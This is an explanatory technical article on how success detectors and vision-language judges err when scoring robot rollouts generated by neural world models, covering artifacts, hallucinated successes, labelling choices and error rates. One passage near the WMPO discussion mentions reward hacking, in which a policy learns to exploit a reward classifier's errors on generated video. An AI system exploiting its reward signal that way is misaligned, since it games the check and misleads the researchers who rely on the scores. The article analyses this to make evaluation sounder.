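# How success detectors perform on frames generated by neural simulators

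## Success detectors, neural simulators and why generated frames are a different input

A success detector, or judge, is a model that takes a task instruction and images of an attempt and returns a verdict or score on whether the attempt completed the task. The instruction might be "put the eggplant into the blue sink", and the images might be ten frames from a camera above a robot arm. Researchers who build robots and game-playing agents rely on these detectors because few tasks have an automatic test of completion and people cannot watch every attempt.

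Developers trained or tested most success detectors on camera footage, or on images from conventional simulators and game engines. Researchers now also run them on video from neural simulators, or world models, which learn to generate the next frames of a scene from past frames and the agent's actions. Generated video can contain faults that neither a camera nor an engine produces. For example, a cup may melt into the table or vanish between two frames. If the task was to move the cup, the fault affects the very object the detector must check to judge success.

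### Two kinds of success detector

A vision-language judge is a general model for images and text that a developer has prompted or fine-tuned to assess attempts at a task. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as question answering. Their judge, a fine-tuned version of DeepMind's Flamingo model, received a short clip with a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" and answered yes or no. Each clip consisted of eight frames taken from a 211-frame stretch of video. The correct answers used in training came from human raters, who had marked the frame at which each attempt succeeded.

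An attempt usually spans several clips, so Du and colleagues needed a rule for combining the answers. When success depended on the final state of the scene, they counted an attempt as successful if the first clip showed failure and the last showed success. When the task was a behaviour, one "yes" on any clip was enough. Under this second rule, a single mistaken "yes" makes the whole attempt count as a success, and a longer attempt has more chances for such a mistake.

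Later judges vary the inputs and outputs. The model released with *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) takes the instruction, ten frames and the final frame from each additional camera, if there are any, and outputs probabilities of success and failure instead of a written answer. Other judges output a grade for progress.

A reward classifier is a smaller success detector that a developer trains on labelled images or clips to output success or failure. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built both a reward classifier and a vision-language judge for *WoVR*, a system for training robots inside a world model. The classifier is a small image-recognition network that estimates the probability of success from one generated frame and counts 0.5 or more as a success. The judge takes four consecutive frames with the task description and picks a progress level from 0 to 10. The judge's graded scores sped up early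 training, but training with either detector led to similar final performance. Generating and scoring attempts took about three times as long with the judge. Jiang and colleagues used the classifier for their main experiments.

Small classifiers have a narrow range of use. Du and colleagues point out that a reward model for fixed tasks and conditions typically needs new labelled data and retraining when the conditions change. They hoped a pretrained vision-language model would cope with new wording, camera angles and objects. Their tests did not include generated video, which is another change of conditions.

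### Camera, engine and neural simulator

A camera frame records light from a real scene. Even if the image is dark or grainy, a cup in that scene had an actual position when the frame was captured, and a person there could have checked it.

An engine works from a program state, a list of every object's position, orientation and contacts. The renderer draws the image from that list. A programmer can check whether the cube is in the bowl by comparing two sets of coordinates, without using the image. This makes engine-rendered frames convenient for testing a success detector, since the program supplies the right answer.

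A neural simulator usually has no variable that holds an object's position. A cup, for example, exists only as a pattern of pixels, or as a block of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) named the missing reward function as a major bottleneck for using video models as simulators. Their method, since renamed WorldGym, gets its reward by asking GPT-4o whether the generated frames show a completed task. The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025), which Google DeepMind also let practise in worlds generated by its neural simulator Genie 3, likewise gets its rewards from a Gemini model.

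Another difference is that a camera frame or an engine frame always comes from a scene in which the cup had a definite position. A generated frame can show a cup half merged with the gripper, so there may be no correct answer to whether the gripper holds the cup. A detector that can only output "yes" or "no" will still output one of them.

### What researchers use the verdicts for

The first use is to evaluate policies, the rules by which agents choose actions from what they observe. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), three robot policies attempt 17 tasks inside five world models, and Claude Opus 5.5 judges each attempt from frames 0, 20 and 40.

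A robot can also use verdicts to choose its next action. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) generated the predicted outcomes of 13 candidate action sequences, scored the resulting images with a vision-language model and executed the highest-scoring sequence. This raised a real robot's success rate on unfamiliar objects from 23.75% to 66.25%.

Finally, a verdict can serve as the reward in training. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, had GPT-4o mark rollouts of up to 40 steps in a world model as complete or incomplete, and updated the policy towards the actions in the rollouts that passed. (A rollout is one attempt by a policy from start to end.)

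These uses have different requirements. Cui and colleagues note that choosing an action requires only that the scores rank the candidates correctly. Estimating how often a policy succeeds requires verdicts that are correct in absolute terms, or at least wrong by a known amount.

### One generated rollout, step by step

Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, describe the generation loop for Ctrl-World, a world model of robot manipulation:

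1. The rollout starts from one real observation: a frame from each of three cameras and the position of the robot's hand. The model expects a history of six frames, so the program fills the history with copies of the first.
2. The policy chooses a sequence of actions, which the program passes to the model as target positions for the hand.
3. The model generates the next five frames for all three cameras.
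4. The program adds the new frames to the history, and the oldest ones drop out.
5. The policy chooses its next actions from the generated frames, and the loop returns to step 3.

After two rounds, the six-frame history contains no camera frames. Bardhan and colleagues tested rollouts of 14 rounds, or 70 frames, so the history held only frames the model had generated for the last twelve rounds.

Researchers call this kind of generation autoregressive. *Clean Forcing* (2026), on general video generation, writes the probability of a video *x* made of *K* chunks as

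$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p\left(x^{(k)} \mid x^{(<k)}, c\right)$$

where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the chunk in position *k*, *x*⁽<ᵏ⁾ is everything before it and *c* is the condition, which is a text prompt in that paper and the robot's actions in a robot world model. During ordinary training, the earlier chunks come from recorded video. During a rollout they come from the model's own output. The usual name for this mismatch is exposure bias, or drift, and *BAgger* (2025) describes the result as a cascade: an error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Bardhan and colleagues argue that more training of the ordinary kind cannot cure it, because a flawed history never occurs in the training data.

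A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each chunk goes wrong with probability ε, and that one error spoils every later chunk as well. An error in chunk *k* then spoils *K* − *k* + 1 chunks, and the expected number of spoiled chunks is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(K + (K-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the length. If every error stayed in its own chunk, the figure would be only ε*K*. With 14 chunks and a 2% chance of error, that is 0.28 spoiled chunks against 2.1. The analysis in *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2025) arrives at the same two rates, linear growth in expectation and quadratic growth in the worst case.

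Measured drift can grow more slowly than in the worst case. Jiang and colleagues compared their generated video with the matching frames from LIBERO, an engine-based robot simulator, using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance (lower is better). The distance was 0.047 for rollouts of 128 frames, 0.063 for 256 and 0.091 for 512. It roughly doubled as the length quadrupled, whereas quadratic growth in total error would have quadrupled the average per frame. Drift was lower partly because their model always keeps the first real frame in its input. In a separate test on one group of LIBERO tasks, removing that frame raised the distance at 512 frames from 0.091 to 0.133.

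Jiang and colleagues identify changes in the policy as another source of error besides rollout length. As training changes the policy, it produces actions unlike those in the world model's training data, and the model's predictions fail more often on those actions. A short rollout may therefore be less reliable than a longer one if its actions are less like the training data.

### The artifacts that result

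An artifact is a visible fault of generation. Five kinds matter most for success detection:

- Blur, where edges and small parts lose definition. One prompt in *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a testbed of Game Boy games, warns the model choosing an action that the predicted screens are "blurry and imperfect" and tells it to go by the overall change and not by fine detail.
- Flicker, where brightness, texture or outlines change from frame to frame with no cause in the scene.
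- Object change, where a thing alters its shape or identity. Bardhan and colleagues show a bowl that dissolves into a blob within seconds.
- Disappearance. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange that vanishes while the robot is handling it.
- Inconsistent geometry, where the layout shifts or a solid body loses its structure, as the robot arm itself does in some of the rollouts from Bardhan and colleagues' baseline model.

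Treating one fault may worsen another. *BAgger* reports that adding noise to the frames in the history, a common treatment for drift, often harms consistency over time, which a viewer would see as flicker. Jiang and colleagues found that mild noise improved all four of their quality measures at 512 frames, so the harm probably depends on the model and how much noise is added.

The faults are not spread evenly over the picture. Cui and colleagues explain that the action input largely fixes how the arm moves, and the starting frames already contain the background, but the model has to learn from data what happens when the arm touches something. Quevedo and colleagues suspect that their training data contained far fewer frames of contact than of plain arm movement. This is a problem for success detectors, because their verdicts usually depend on the objects and seldom on the background. A good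 score for overall image quality is therefore weak evidence that the frames are suitable for judging success. Bardhan and colleagues warn that a world model can get high full-frame scores from a static background while getting the moving objects wrong.

Some errors leave no artifact, so checking for blur or flicker would not catch them. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a clean, plausible video of a successful grasp, generated from actions that failed on the real robot.

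### Counting the errors

Researchers evaluate a success detector by comparing its verdicts with labels treated as correct. Each comparison has one of four possible results. The table gives an invented example with 200 rollouts, 40 labeled "success" and 160 labeled "failure".

| | Labelled success | Labelled failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "success" | 32 true positives | 24 false positives |
| Verdict "failure" | 8 false negatives | 136 true negatives |

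A false positive is a verdict of success on an attempt labeled "failure", and a false negative is a verdict of failure on an attempt labeled "success". The false positive rate here is 24 out of 160, or 15%, and the false negative rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label, which here is (32 + 136) / 200, or 84%. A detector that always answers "failure" would do almost as well on the same rollouts, scoring 80%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of correct verdicts among labelled successes (80%) and among labelled failures (85%). The detector in the table scores 82.5% on this measure, and the one that always answers "failure" scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Du and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason, as does *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of thirteen detectors on robot tasks.

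Balanced accuracy can also be high when many of the success verdicts are wrong. In the table, the detector is right on at least 80% of each class, yet 24 of its 56 success verdicts (43%) are wrong. Failures outnumber successes four to one, so even a modest false positive rate produces many false positives. Keeping only the rollouts that passed, for example as training data, would give a set that is nearly half failures.

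All of these figures depend on the labels, and a generated rollout can have two labels. The depicted outcome is what a careful human says the video shows. The executed outcome is what happens when the same actions are run in the real world or a reference simulator.

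## Choosing the label: what the video shows or what would have happened

The depicted outcome and the executed outcome can disagree. Suppose a real robot closes its gripper just to the left of a cup, so the cup stays on the table. Given the same actions, a neural simulator generates a video in which the cup rises with the gripper, and the success detector returns "success". That verdict is a true positive if the label is the depicted outcome, but a false positive if the label is the executed outcome.

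A video like this is a hallucinated success, meaning that it shows the task completed although the same actions would fail when executed. The word "hallucination" has more than one meaning in this literature. Jiang and colleagues use it for a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes, while *PiL-World* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the point at which a video visibly stops being credible.

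### Simulator errors and judge errors

Let *T* = 1 if the actions succeed when executed, *D* = 1 if the generated video shows success and *J* = 1 if the judge's verdict is "success". Each is 0 otherwise. The false positive rate against the executed outcome is P(*J* = 1 | *T* = 0), the probability of a success verdict when the actions fail. The simulator may have drawn the failing attempt as a success or as a failure, so the rate is a sum over both cases:

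$$P(J{=}1 \mid T{=}0) = P(D{=}1 \mid T{=}0)\,P(J{=}1 \mid D{=}1, T{=}0) + P(D{=}0 \mid T{=}0)\,P(J{=}1 \mid D{=}0, T{=}0)$$

In words:

- P(*D* = 1 | *T* = 0) is how often the simulator draws a failing attempt as a success. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this rate optimism bias. The judge has no influence on it.
- P(*J* = 1 | *D* = 1, *T* = 0) is how often the judge passes those hallucinated successes. A judge that reads videos well passes nearly all of them.
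- P(*D* = 0 | *T* = 0) is how often the simulator correctly draws a failing attempt as a failure.
- P(*J* = 1 | *D* = 0, *T* = 0) is how often the judge passes a video that shows a failure. This is the judge's own error.

Take 100 action sequences that fail when executed. The simulator draws 10 of them as successes and 90 as failures. The judge passes 90% of the depicted successes and 8% of the depicted failures:

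| What the video shows | Videos | Share the judge passes | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Failure | 90 | 8% | 7.2 |
| Total | 100 | | 16.2 |

A perfect judge would pass all 10 depicted successes and none of the depicted failures, so it would still report 10 false successes. A better judge can therefore remove at most 6.2 of the 16.2 false successes. If the simulator instead showed every failure correctly and the judge stayed the same, 8 false successes would remain.

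The judge in this example also rejects one of the 10 depicted successes. It misjudges the video, but its verdict happens to match the executed outcome, which was a failure. A judge that missed more depicted successes would score even better on these 100 sequences, although it would also reject attempts that really worked. A lower false positive rate against the executed outcome therefore does not prove that a judge classifies videos more accurately.

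Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the simulator's share of the error directly in *DreamTrue*. They ran 240 action sequences from four robot policies in RoboTwin, an engine-based simulator, and gave the same sequences to two world models, Ctrl-World and their own. Human annotators decided which generated videos showed success. Ctrl-World's videos showed success for 26 of the 144 sequences that failed in RoboTwin (18%) and failure for 13 of the 96 that succeeded (14%). The counts for the team's own model were 12 (8%) and 11 (11%). Even a judge that agreed with the annotators on every Ctrl-World video would have a false positive rate of 18% when scored against the RoboTwin outcomes.

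Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Of the 240 videos generated by Li and colleagues' model, 97 showed a success, compared with 96 successes in execution, an overall bias of only 0.42 percentage points. Yet 23 of the videos showed the wrong outcome, which matters to anyone who relies on a single rollout.

Without a label for what a video shows, it is hard to tell whether an error came from the video or the detector. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge generated videos from 12 frames each and compared its verdicts with the outcomes in the reference simulator. In one test of 100 clips, GPT-5.4 rejected all 50 of the simulator's successes when a baseline world model generated the videos, and 32 of 50 when the paper's own model did. The judge was the same both times, so the improvement presumably came from the videos. The 32 remaining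 errors are harder to attribute, because either the videos did not show the completed task or GPT-5.4 did not notice it.

### Collecting the executed outcome

To obtain *T*, researchers must run the actions from the same starting state as the generated video. A reference simulator is cheaper than a real robot, but its physics is also approximate.

Researchers need to run even actions that look certain to fail before labelling them. Yang and colleagues take a successful action sequence, spoil it by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, and assume that the result fails. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adopted the same kinds of change in *World Models Dream of Success* but executed each altered sequence before labelling it. In their test set for one group of LIBERO tasks, 484 altered sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. Assuming failure throughout would have mislabelled 71% of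 these sequences, though many of the changes were probably too mild to cause failure, because Xu and colleagues deliberately varied the severity.

The requirement of identical actions is hard to meet when the policy reacts to what it sees. Ma and colleagues start a real attempt and an imagined one from the same observation. The policy then responds to camera frames in the real attempt and generated frames in the imagined one, so its actions soon differ. The real result therefore no longer shows what the imagined actions would have done. Success rates over many attempts remain comparable, but a single mismatch does not prove a simulator error. *SC3-Eval* (2026) covers both situations. In one mode the world model receives the real robot's recorded actions, and in the other the policy reacts to generated frames.

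Asking viewers whether a video looks physically right is a poor substitute for running the actions. For *Dream.exe* (2026), four annotators rated generated videos of robots on five-point scales. Their ratings of physical plausibility had almost no correlation (−0.03) with task success when the actions were executed. The video model with the best plausibility rating came last on one of the success measures.

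### Collecting the depicted outcome

For *D*, several people watch each generated video independently, and the majority vote sets the label. Raters need a written criterion, which should match the one used for *T*. Otherwise, a difference between two definitions of success will look like a simulator error. Li and colleagues asked annotators whether the video met RoboTwin's own success conditions, such as handing over a block without dropping it. The protocol in *SC3-Eval* splits the decision into yes-or-no questions for each object, covering whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object, and placed it.

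Raters should also not know where a video came from. Li and colleagues hid the names of the world model and the policy and shuffled the videos separately for each annotator. *SC3-Eval* mixes real and generated clips in random order, all at the same resolution so that image size does not reveal the source.

Showing raters the reference video changes what they judge. In *WorldSimProbe* (2026), three annotators saw the generated video beside the reference simulator's video and rated from 1 to 5 how well the generated video reproduced the behaviour. Clips with an average rating of 3 or more counted as faithful. A clip could earn a 3 if the robot moved correctly but the objects responded differently, so a "faithful" clip might still show the wrong task outcome. This rating tests the simulator and cannot be used in place of *D*.

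A majority vote removes only some mistakes. If each of three raters is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Raters' errors are not independent when the video is unclear. Three people looking at the same grey smear may all guess, and their vote will still produce a label.

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

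$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators independently marked failures in each of 914 generated clips. Kappa for whether a clip contained a failure was 0.74 overall, falling from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for clips over 80 seconds. For failures of task progress, the category closest to a success label, it was 0.79.

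Li and colleagues had three annotators look for defects in 960 videos and found similar agreement, with a kappa of 0.78 for any defect, 0.71 for defects in objects and 0.70 for defects in interactions. For defects in the robot's body, kappa was only 0.44 even though pairs of annotators agreed 99.65% of the time. These defects were so rare that chance alone would produce about 99.4% agreement. Because a low kappa can reflect how rare a fault is, reporting the raw agreement as well is helpful.

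Human disagreement also limits what a test of a judge can show, because on long clips a second person would also have disagreed with some of the labels the judge appears to get wrong.

### Videos that cannot be judged

Raters need a third option, "cannot be judged", for videos with no clear outcome, such as one in which the cup vanishes as the gripper closes. Without it, they must label such a video a success or a failure, and their choice changes the judge's measured error rates.

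Suppose that of 100 generated rollouts, 30 show success, 50 show failure and 20 break down. The judge passes 27 of the successes, 4 of the failures and 10 of the broken videos.

| Treatment of the 20 broken videos | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4/50 = 8% | 3/30 = 10% |
| Labelled failures | 14/70 = 20% | 3/30 = 10% |
| Labelled successes | 4/50 = 8% | 13/50 = 26% |

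The judge and its verdicts are the same in every row. The choice of label can also make a judge look better. If it had rejected all 20 broken videos, labelling them failures would lower its false positive rate from 8% to 4/70, or 5.7%. It is clearer to leave these videos out of both rates and report separately how many the judge passed.

Broken videos also distort estimates of simulator error. Yang and colleagues warn that a low optimism bias doesn't show a model is reliable if its videos are poor, because such a model rarely generates a recognisable success. The third label adds a third term to the equation for false positives: the probability that a failing attempt produces an unjudgeable video, multiplied by the probability that the judge marks that video as a success.

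In the human evaluation in *Mitty* (2025), raters label each video a success or a failure. They ignore small distortions that do not affect the task, but count hovering objects and implausible interactions as failures. Under this rule, the cup that rises after a missed grasp is a failure, though another rater might have called it a depicted success. However, a broken video gets the same label as a clear video of a failed attempt. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes a four-level score with a similar problem. The score combines task success with video fidelity, so it does not separate the policy's failures from the simulator's.

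*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) labels task success separately from visual validity, meaning whether the video is coherent enough to judge. Three annotators vote on each. When the evaluator supplies rewards for training, the procedure weights them by a validity score and excludes rollouts whose validity is too low.

Ma and colleagues measure when a rollout breaks down using the hallucination-free ratio, which is the position of the first obvious hallucination as a share of the rollout's length. On a cube-sorting task, Ctrl-World's rollouts had an average ratio of 39.5%. The success rate was 11.5% in the imagined rollouts and 83.3% on the real robot. If raters counted broken rollouts as failures, part of that gap came from videos that had stopped showing the task properly rather than from videos that clearly showed a failed attempt.

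Automatic filters can discard some broken clips before anyone scores them. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports rejection rates for over 10,000 clips generated by early versions of its models. The filter rejected 7.3% because the robot's hand was not properly visible, 3.5% for damage to the arm, 0.9% for poor image quality and 0.4% for uneven motion. These checks cover the robot and the general picture, so a clip in which a cup vanishes could still pass all four.

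Discarding videos also changes which attempts remain, because simulators tend to break down when the robot touches something. *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (2026) tested a filter based on an anomaly score. GPT-4o gave a success rate of 66.2% on randomly chosen rollouts and 74.6% on low-anomaly ones, closer to the real robot's 79.0%. However, the rate for high-anomaly rollouts was also higher than for random ones, at 70.2%. On the eggplant-lifting task, filtering lowered the estimate from 74% to 64%, further from the real rate of 75%. The better average is weak evidence that the filter removed the misleading videos. Anyone who filters should at least report how many rollouts were discarded and from which tasks.

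### Which label to use

The right label depends on the decision that follows from the test:

| Label | Question it answers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Depicted outcome | Does the judge read the video correctly? | Comparing or improving judges |
| Executed outcome | Would these actions have worked? | Checking verdicts used to evaluate policies, choose actions or reward training |
| Both, on the same rollouts | Does the error come from the simulator or the judge? | Deciding which of them to repair |
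| Cannot be judged | Does the video show an outcome at all? | Discarding or regenerating rollouts |

Using executed outcomes as labels when fine-tuning a judge on generated video marks every hallucinated success as a failure, even though the frames show a completed task. The judge can learn to reject these videos only if they contain a clue, such as a gap between the gripper and the rising cup. Without a clue, the judge can't tell a hallucinated success from a real one, and these labels may teach it to reject both.

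## Error rates on real and engine-rendered video

A recording of a robot, either real or in an engine-based simulator, shows what happened when the actions were executed. One label therefore covers both the depicted and the executed outcome, unless the camera failed to capture the result. A success detector's errors on these recordings can't come from a neural simulator, so they are the baseline for its errors on generated video. For example, if a detector misses a third of successes on camera footage, a similar rate on generated rollouts doesn't show that the generated frames caused the errors.

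Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on LIBERO and on RT-1, a collection of real-robot recordings. In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) tested GPT-5 on clips from RoboArena, where people set tasks for real robot arms and grade the attempts. Both teams then used their models to judge generated rollouts. Chen tested RoboJev on robot recordings and describes no generated video in any of the test sets.

| Judge | Clips | Source of labels | False positive rate | False negative rate |
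|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Quevedo and colleagues) | LIBERO-Object, engine-rendered | Simulator | Very low | 5% |
| GPT-4o (Quevedo and colleagues) | RT-1, camera | Dataset | Very low | 19% |
| GPT-5 (Wu and Gao) | 100 RoboArena clips, camera | Human evaluators | 10% | 34% |
| RoboJev (Chen) | 268 clips of the SO-101 robot arm | Dataset | Average of both rates: 4.8% | |
| RoboJev (Chen) | 459 clips from other labs and robots | Dataset | Average of both rates: 21.8% | |

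Chen reports balanced accuracy without separate error rates. Subtracting it from 100% gives the average of the two rates.

### Missed successes and false alarms

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both missed successes more often than they marked failures as successes. Quevedo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instruction and frames sampled from across the video, and asked it to explain its reasoning before answering yes or no. They value GPT-4o's low false positive rate because false positives would make a policy look better than it is.

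Because the videos were small and blurry, the prompt instructed GPT-4o to ignore the identity of objects where necessary, so putting any object in the basket could count as success. The low false positive rate suggests that few of the failed test clips showed a robot completing the task with the wrong object. The test therefore provides little evidence of how GPT-4o would handle that kind of failure.

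Wu and Gao used a stricter prompt, which allowed GPT-5 to label a clip a success only if the robot had fully completed the task. GPT-5 saw the instruction and 32 evenly spaced frames. It passed 33 of the 50 successes and 5 of the 50 failures, so it agreed with the human label on 78 of the 100 clips. Its false positive rate was 10% and its false negative rate was 34%, but these estimates are rough because each class had only 50 clips. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 4% to 21% for false positives and from 22% to 48% for false negatives.

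Reward classifiers can do well on the narrow set of tasks they are trained for. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one to provide rewards for reinforcement learning inside a world model. They started with VideoMAE, a video-recognition network, and trained it on eight-frame clips. The positive examples were the last clips of successful attempts, and the negative examples were earlier clips from those attempts and clips from any point in failed ones.

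The training frames came from 128 or 1,280 attempts that the starting policy made outside the world model. Zhu and colleagues call these attempts "real", but those in their main experiments took place in MimicGen, an engine-based simulator. For a separate test on a physical robot, they collected 128 attempts with that robot.

The classifier achieved an F1 score above 0.95 on all four MimicGen tasks. F1 combines precision, the share of success verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of successes that the classifier finds:

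$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A score above 0.95 means fewer than 11 errors of both kinds together for every 100 true positives. F1 ignores true negatives, so it doesn't determine the false positive rate. If a third of the test attempts were successes, roughly the starting policy's success rate, the false positive rate would be below about 5%.

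The main text of *WMPO* does not specify whether the test clips came from MimicGen or from the world model, so the score can't be counted as validation on generated frames. Zhu and colleagues also cite the score as evidence that the classifier limits reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit errors in its reward. During training, however, the policy can exploit only the classifier's errors on generated video, which a test on MimicGen frames would not measure.

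### The same judge on different recordings

Error rates vary widely even on real video. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models on 2,831 real-robot episodes. Each model graded the final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and its score was the average distance from the correct grade. This measure does not separate false positives from false negatives. For comparison, if the correct grades were spread evenly over the five levels, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

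| Model | Average error | On RoboArena episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B, fine-tuned by Lee and colleagues | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

These averages hide large differences between the 23 groups of recordings. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one group and 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, ranged from 0.100 to 1.394, so testing it only on the easiest group would not have shown how badly it did on the hardest.

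The labelling procedure may have improved GPT-5 mini's position in the ranking by favouring examples that it grades correctly. GPT-5 mini first removed examples whose grade it marked as wrong, and a single human annotator then accepted or rejected each remaining test example while seeing GPT-5 mini's reasoning.

RoboJev's results show a similar gap. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on the SO-101 arm, which also appeared in its training data, and 78.2% on recordings from labs and robots left out of its robot-specific training. The new clips were probably harder to judge as well as less familiar. Chen's starting model, which had not been fine-tuned on the SO-101 recordings, also fell from 88.1% to 79.4% on the new clips. GPT-6 Astra, which saw only four frames per clip, fell from 93.3% to 77.8%.

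RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on the unfamiliar clips. When a judge is calibrated, its probabilities match how often attempts succeed, so about 80% of the attempts it gives an 80% chance do succeed. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 3.2 percentage points on the SO-101 clips and 14.8 on the unfamiliar ones, where RoboJev's probabilities were often too low. Its calibration did not carry over from one set to the other, even though both were camera recordings.

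Chen also had one person label 200 videos from public datasets. The labeller found the outcome ambiguous in 65 of them, and Chen left these out of the accuracy figures. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135. Some recordings, like some generated rollouts, therefore need a "cannot be judged" label.

### Errors on clear footage

Lee and colleagues describe three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for reasoning about robots. In one, the robot had to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. The final frame showed the gripper holding the toy above the towel, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In the other two, the model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to open a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened the same drawer.

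To look for the cause, Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe each video in detail. It identified the objects correctly but got the decisive events wrong. It described the gripper lowering the monkey onto the cloth and the gripper closing around the handle of the drawer that stayed shut. Its description of the successful attempt ended before the drawer opened. They suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence.

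These errors made the model less useful for training robots. When Lee and colleagues used its rewards to train a robot policy on the monkey task, the policy's success rate rose only from 5% to 10%. It reached 50% with rewards from RoboReward 8B and 75% with rewards from a human.

If a success detector passes a generated video of a toy hovering above a towel, the cause may be the same weakness it has on camera footage. Showing that generation made the problem worse would require a comparison with recordings of similar near misses.

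### The loss from showing fewer frames

An early version of the GPT-4o judge saw only the first and last frames. Quevedo and colleagues report its accuracy on four groups of LIBERO tasks, for both engine-rendered video and video from their world model:

| Task group | Engine-rendered | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 59% | 65% |
| LIBERO-Object | 71% | 77% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 83% | 80% |
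| LIBERO-Long | 63% | 83% |

When given frames from the whole video, GPT-4o recognised 95% of successes on LIBERO-Object and mistook very few failures for successes, so its accuracy must have been about 95% or higher. With two frames, its accuracy was 71%. Quevedo and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra frames, but they also stress the importance of prompt tuning, so changes in the prompt's wording may have contributed.

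Chen also found a loss, measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). On the unfamiliar recordings, RoboJev's AUROC fell from 0.890 with ten frames to 0.776 with only the final frame. A single image may not show whether an object is resting on a surface or still moving, or whether the robot did the required steps.

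### From recorded frames to generated ones

Wu and Gao calibrated GPT-5 on camera clips and then used the same prompt to score 455 generated rollouts. Quevedo and colleagues also relied on their tests with recordings. Both teams assumed that a judge's error rates would be similar on recordings and generated video.

To see what this requires, let *k* stand for a kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or an object placed just beside its target. The overall false positive rate is an average over the kinds:

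$$\text{False positive rate} = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{failure}) \times P(\text{verdict of success} \mid k)$$

The false negative rate is the same kind of average over successes. Here the label is the depicted outcome.

A success detector's error rate for a given kind of failure on real or engine-rendered video carries over to generated video only if the detector can rely on the same visual cues in both. In camera footage, a cube that disappears from view above a bowl is almost certainly in the bowl, but in generated video it may have vanished. A detector that has learned to treat the disappearance as a sign of success would do well on recordings and make errors on generated frames.

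How a detector combines clips can magnify a small change in these errors. Zhu and colleagues' classifier checks every run of eight consecutive frames and passes the whole attempt if any run scores above a threshold. A 200-frame video contains 193 such clips. If each clip in a failed attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the attempt would pass 18% of the time. At 0.3% per clip, it would pass 44% of the time. The true figures would be lower because neighbouring clips share most of their frames, so their errors are not independent. But a brief flicker that resembles a completed task could still cause a failed attempt to pass.

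The mix of failures also has to be similar. Suppose that 80% of the failures in a set of recordings are missed grasps, which the judge passes 2% of the time, and 20% are near misses, which it passes 30% of the time. Its false positive rate is then 7.6%. In the generated set, 60% of failures are missed grasps, 20% are near misses, and in the other 20% the object turns into a different one on its way to the target. If the judge passes 40% of these, its false positive rate doubles to 15.2%, even though its error rates on missed grasps and near misses are unchanged. The judge would be more likely to make this kind of error if prompted to disregard object identity, as GPT-4o was.

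An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how a validation set can fail to reveal such a gap. Most of their source recordings showed successful attempts, so they created extra failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not fulfilled. They trained a smaller judge, RoboReward 4B, with and without these examples. The two versions had similar errors on RoboArena, 0.806 and 0.797. On the full benchmark, leaving out the extra failures raised the error from 0.845 to 1.450, a difference that a test on RoboArena alone would not have shown. None of the extra failures involved an object that melted or changed shape, because every video was a real recording.

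Finally, the share of successes should be similar, because it affects how far a success verdict can be trusted even if the error rates stay the same. The next table applies GPT-5's error rates from RoboArena to sets with different shares of successes:

| True share of successes | Share GPT-5 would pass | Success verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 87% |
| 25% | 24% | 69% |
| 10% | 16% | 42% |
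| 5% | 13% | 26% |

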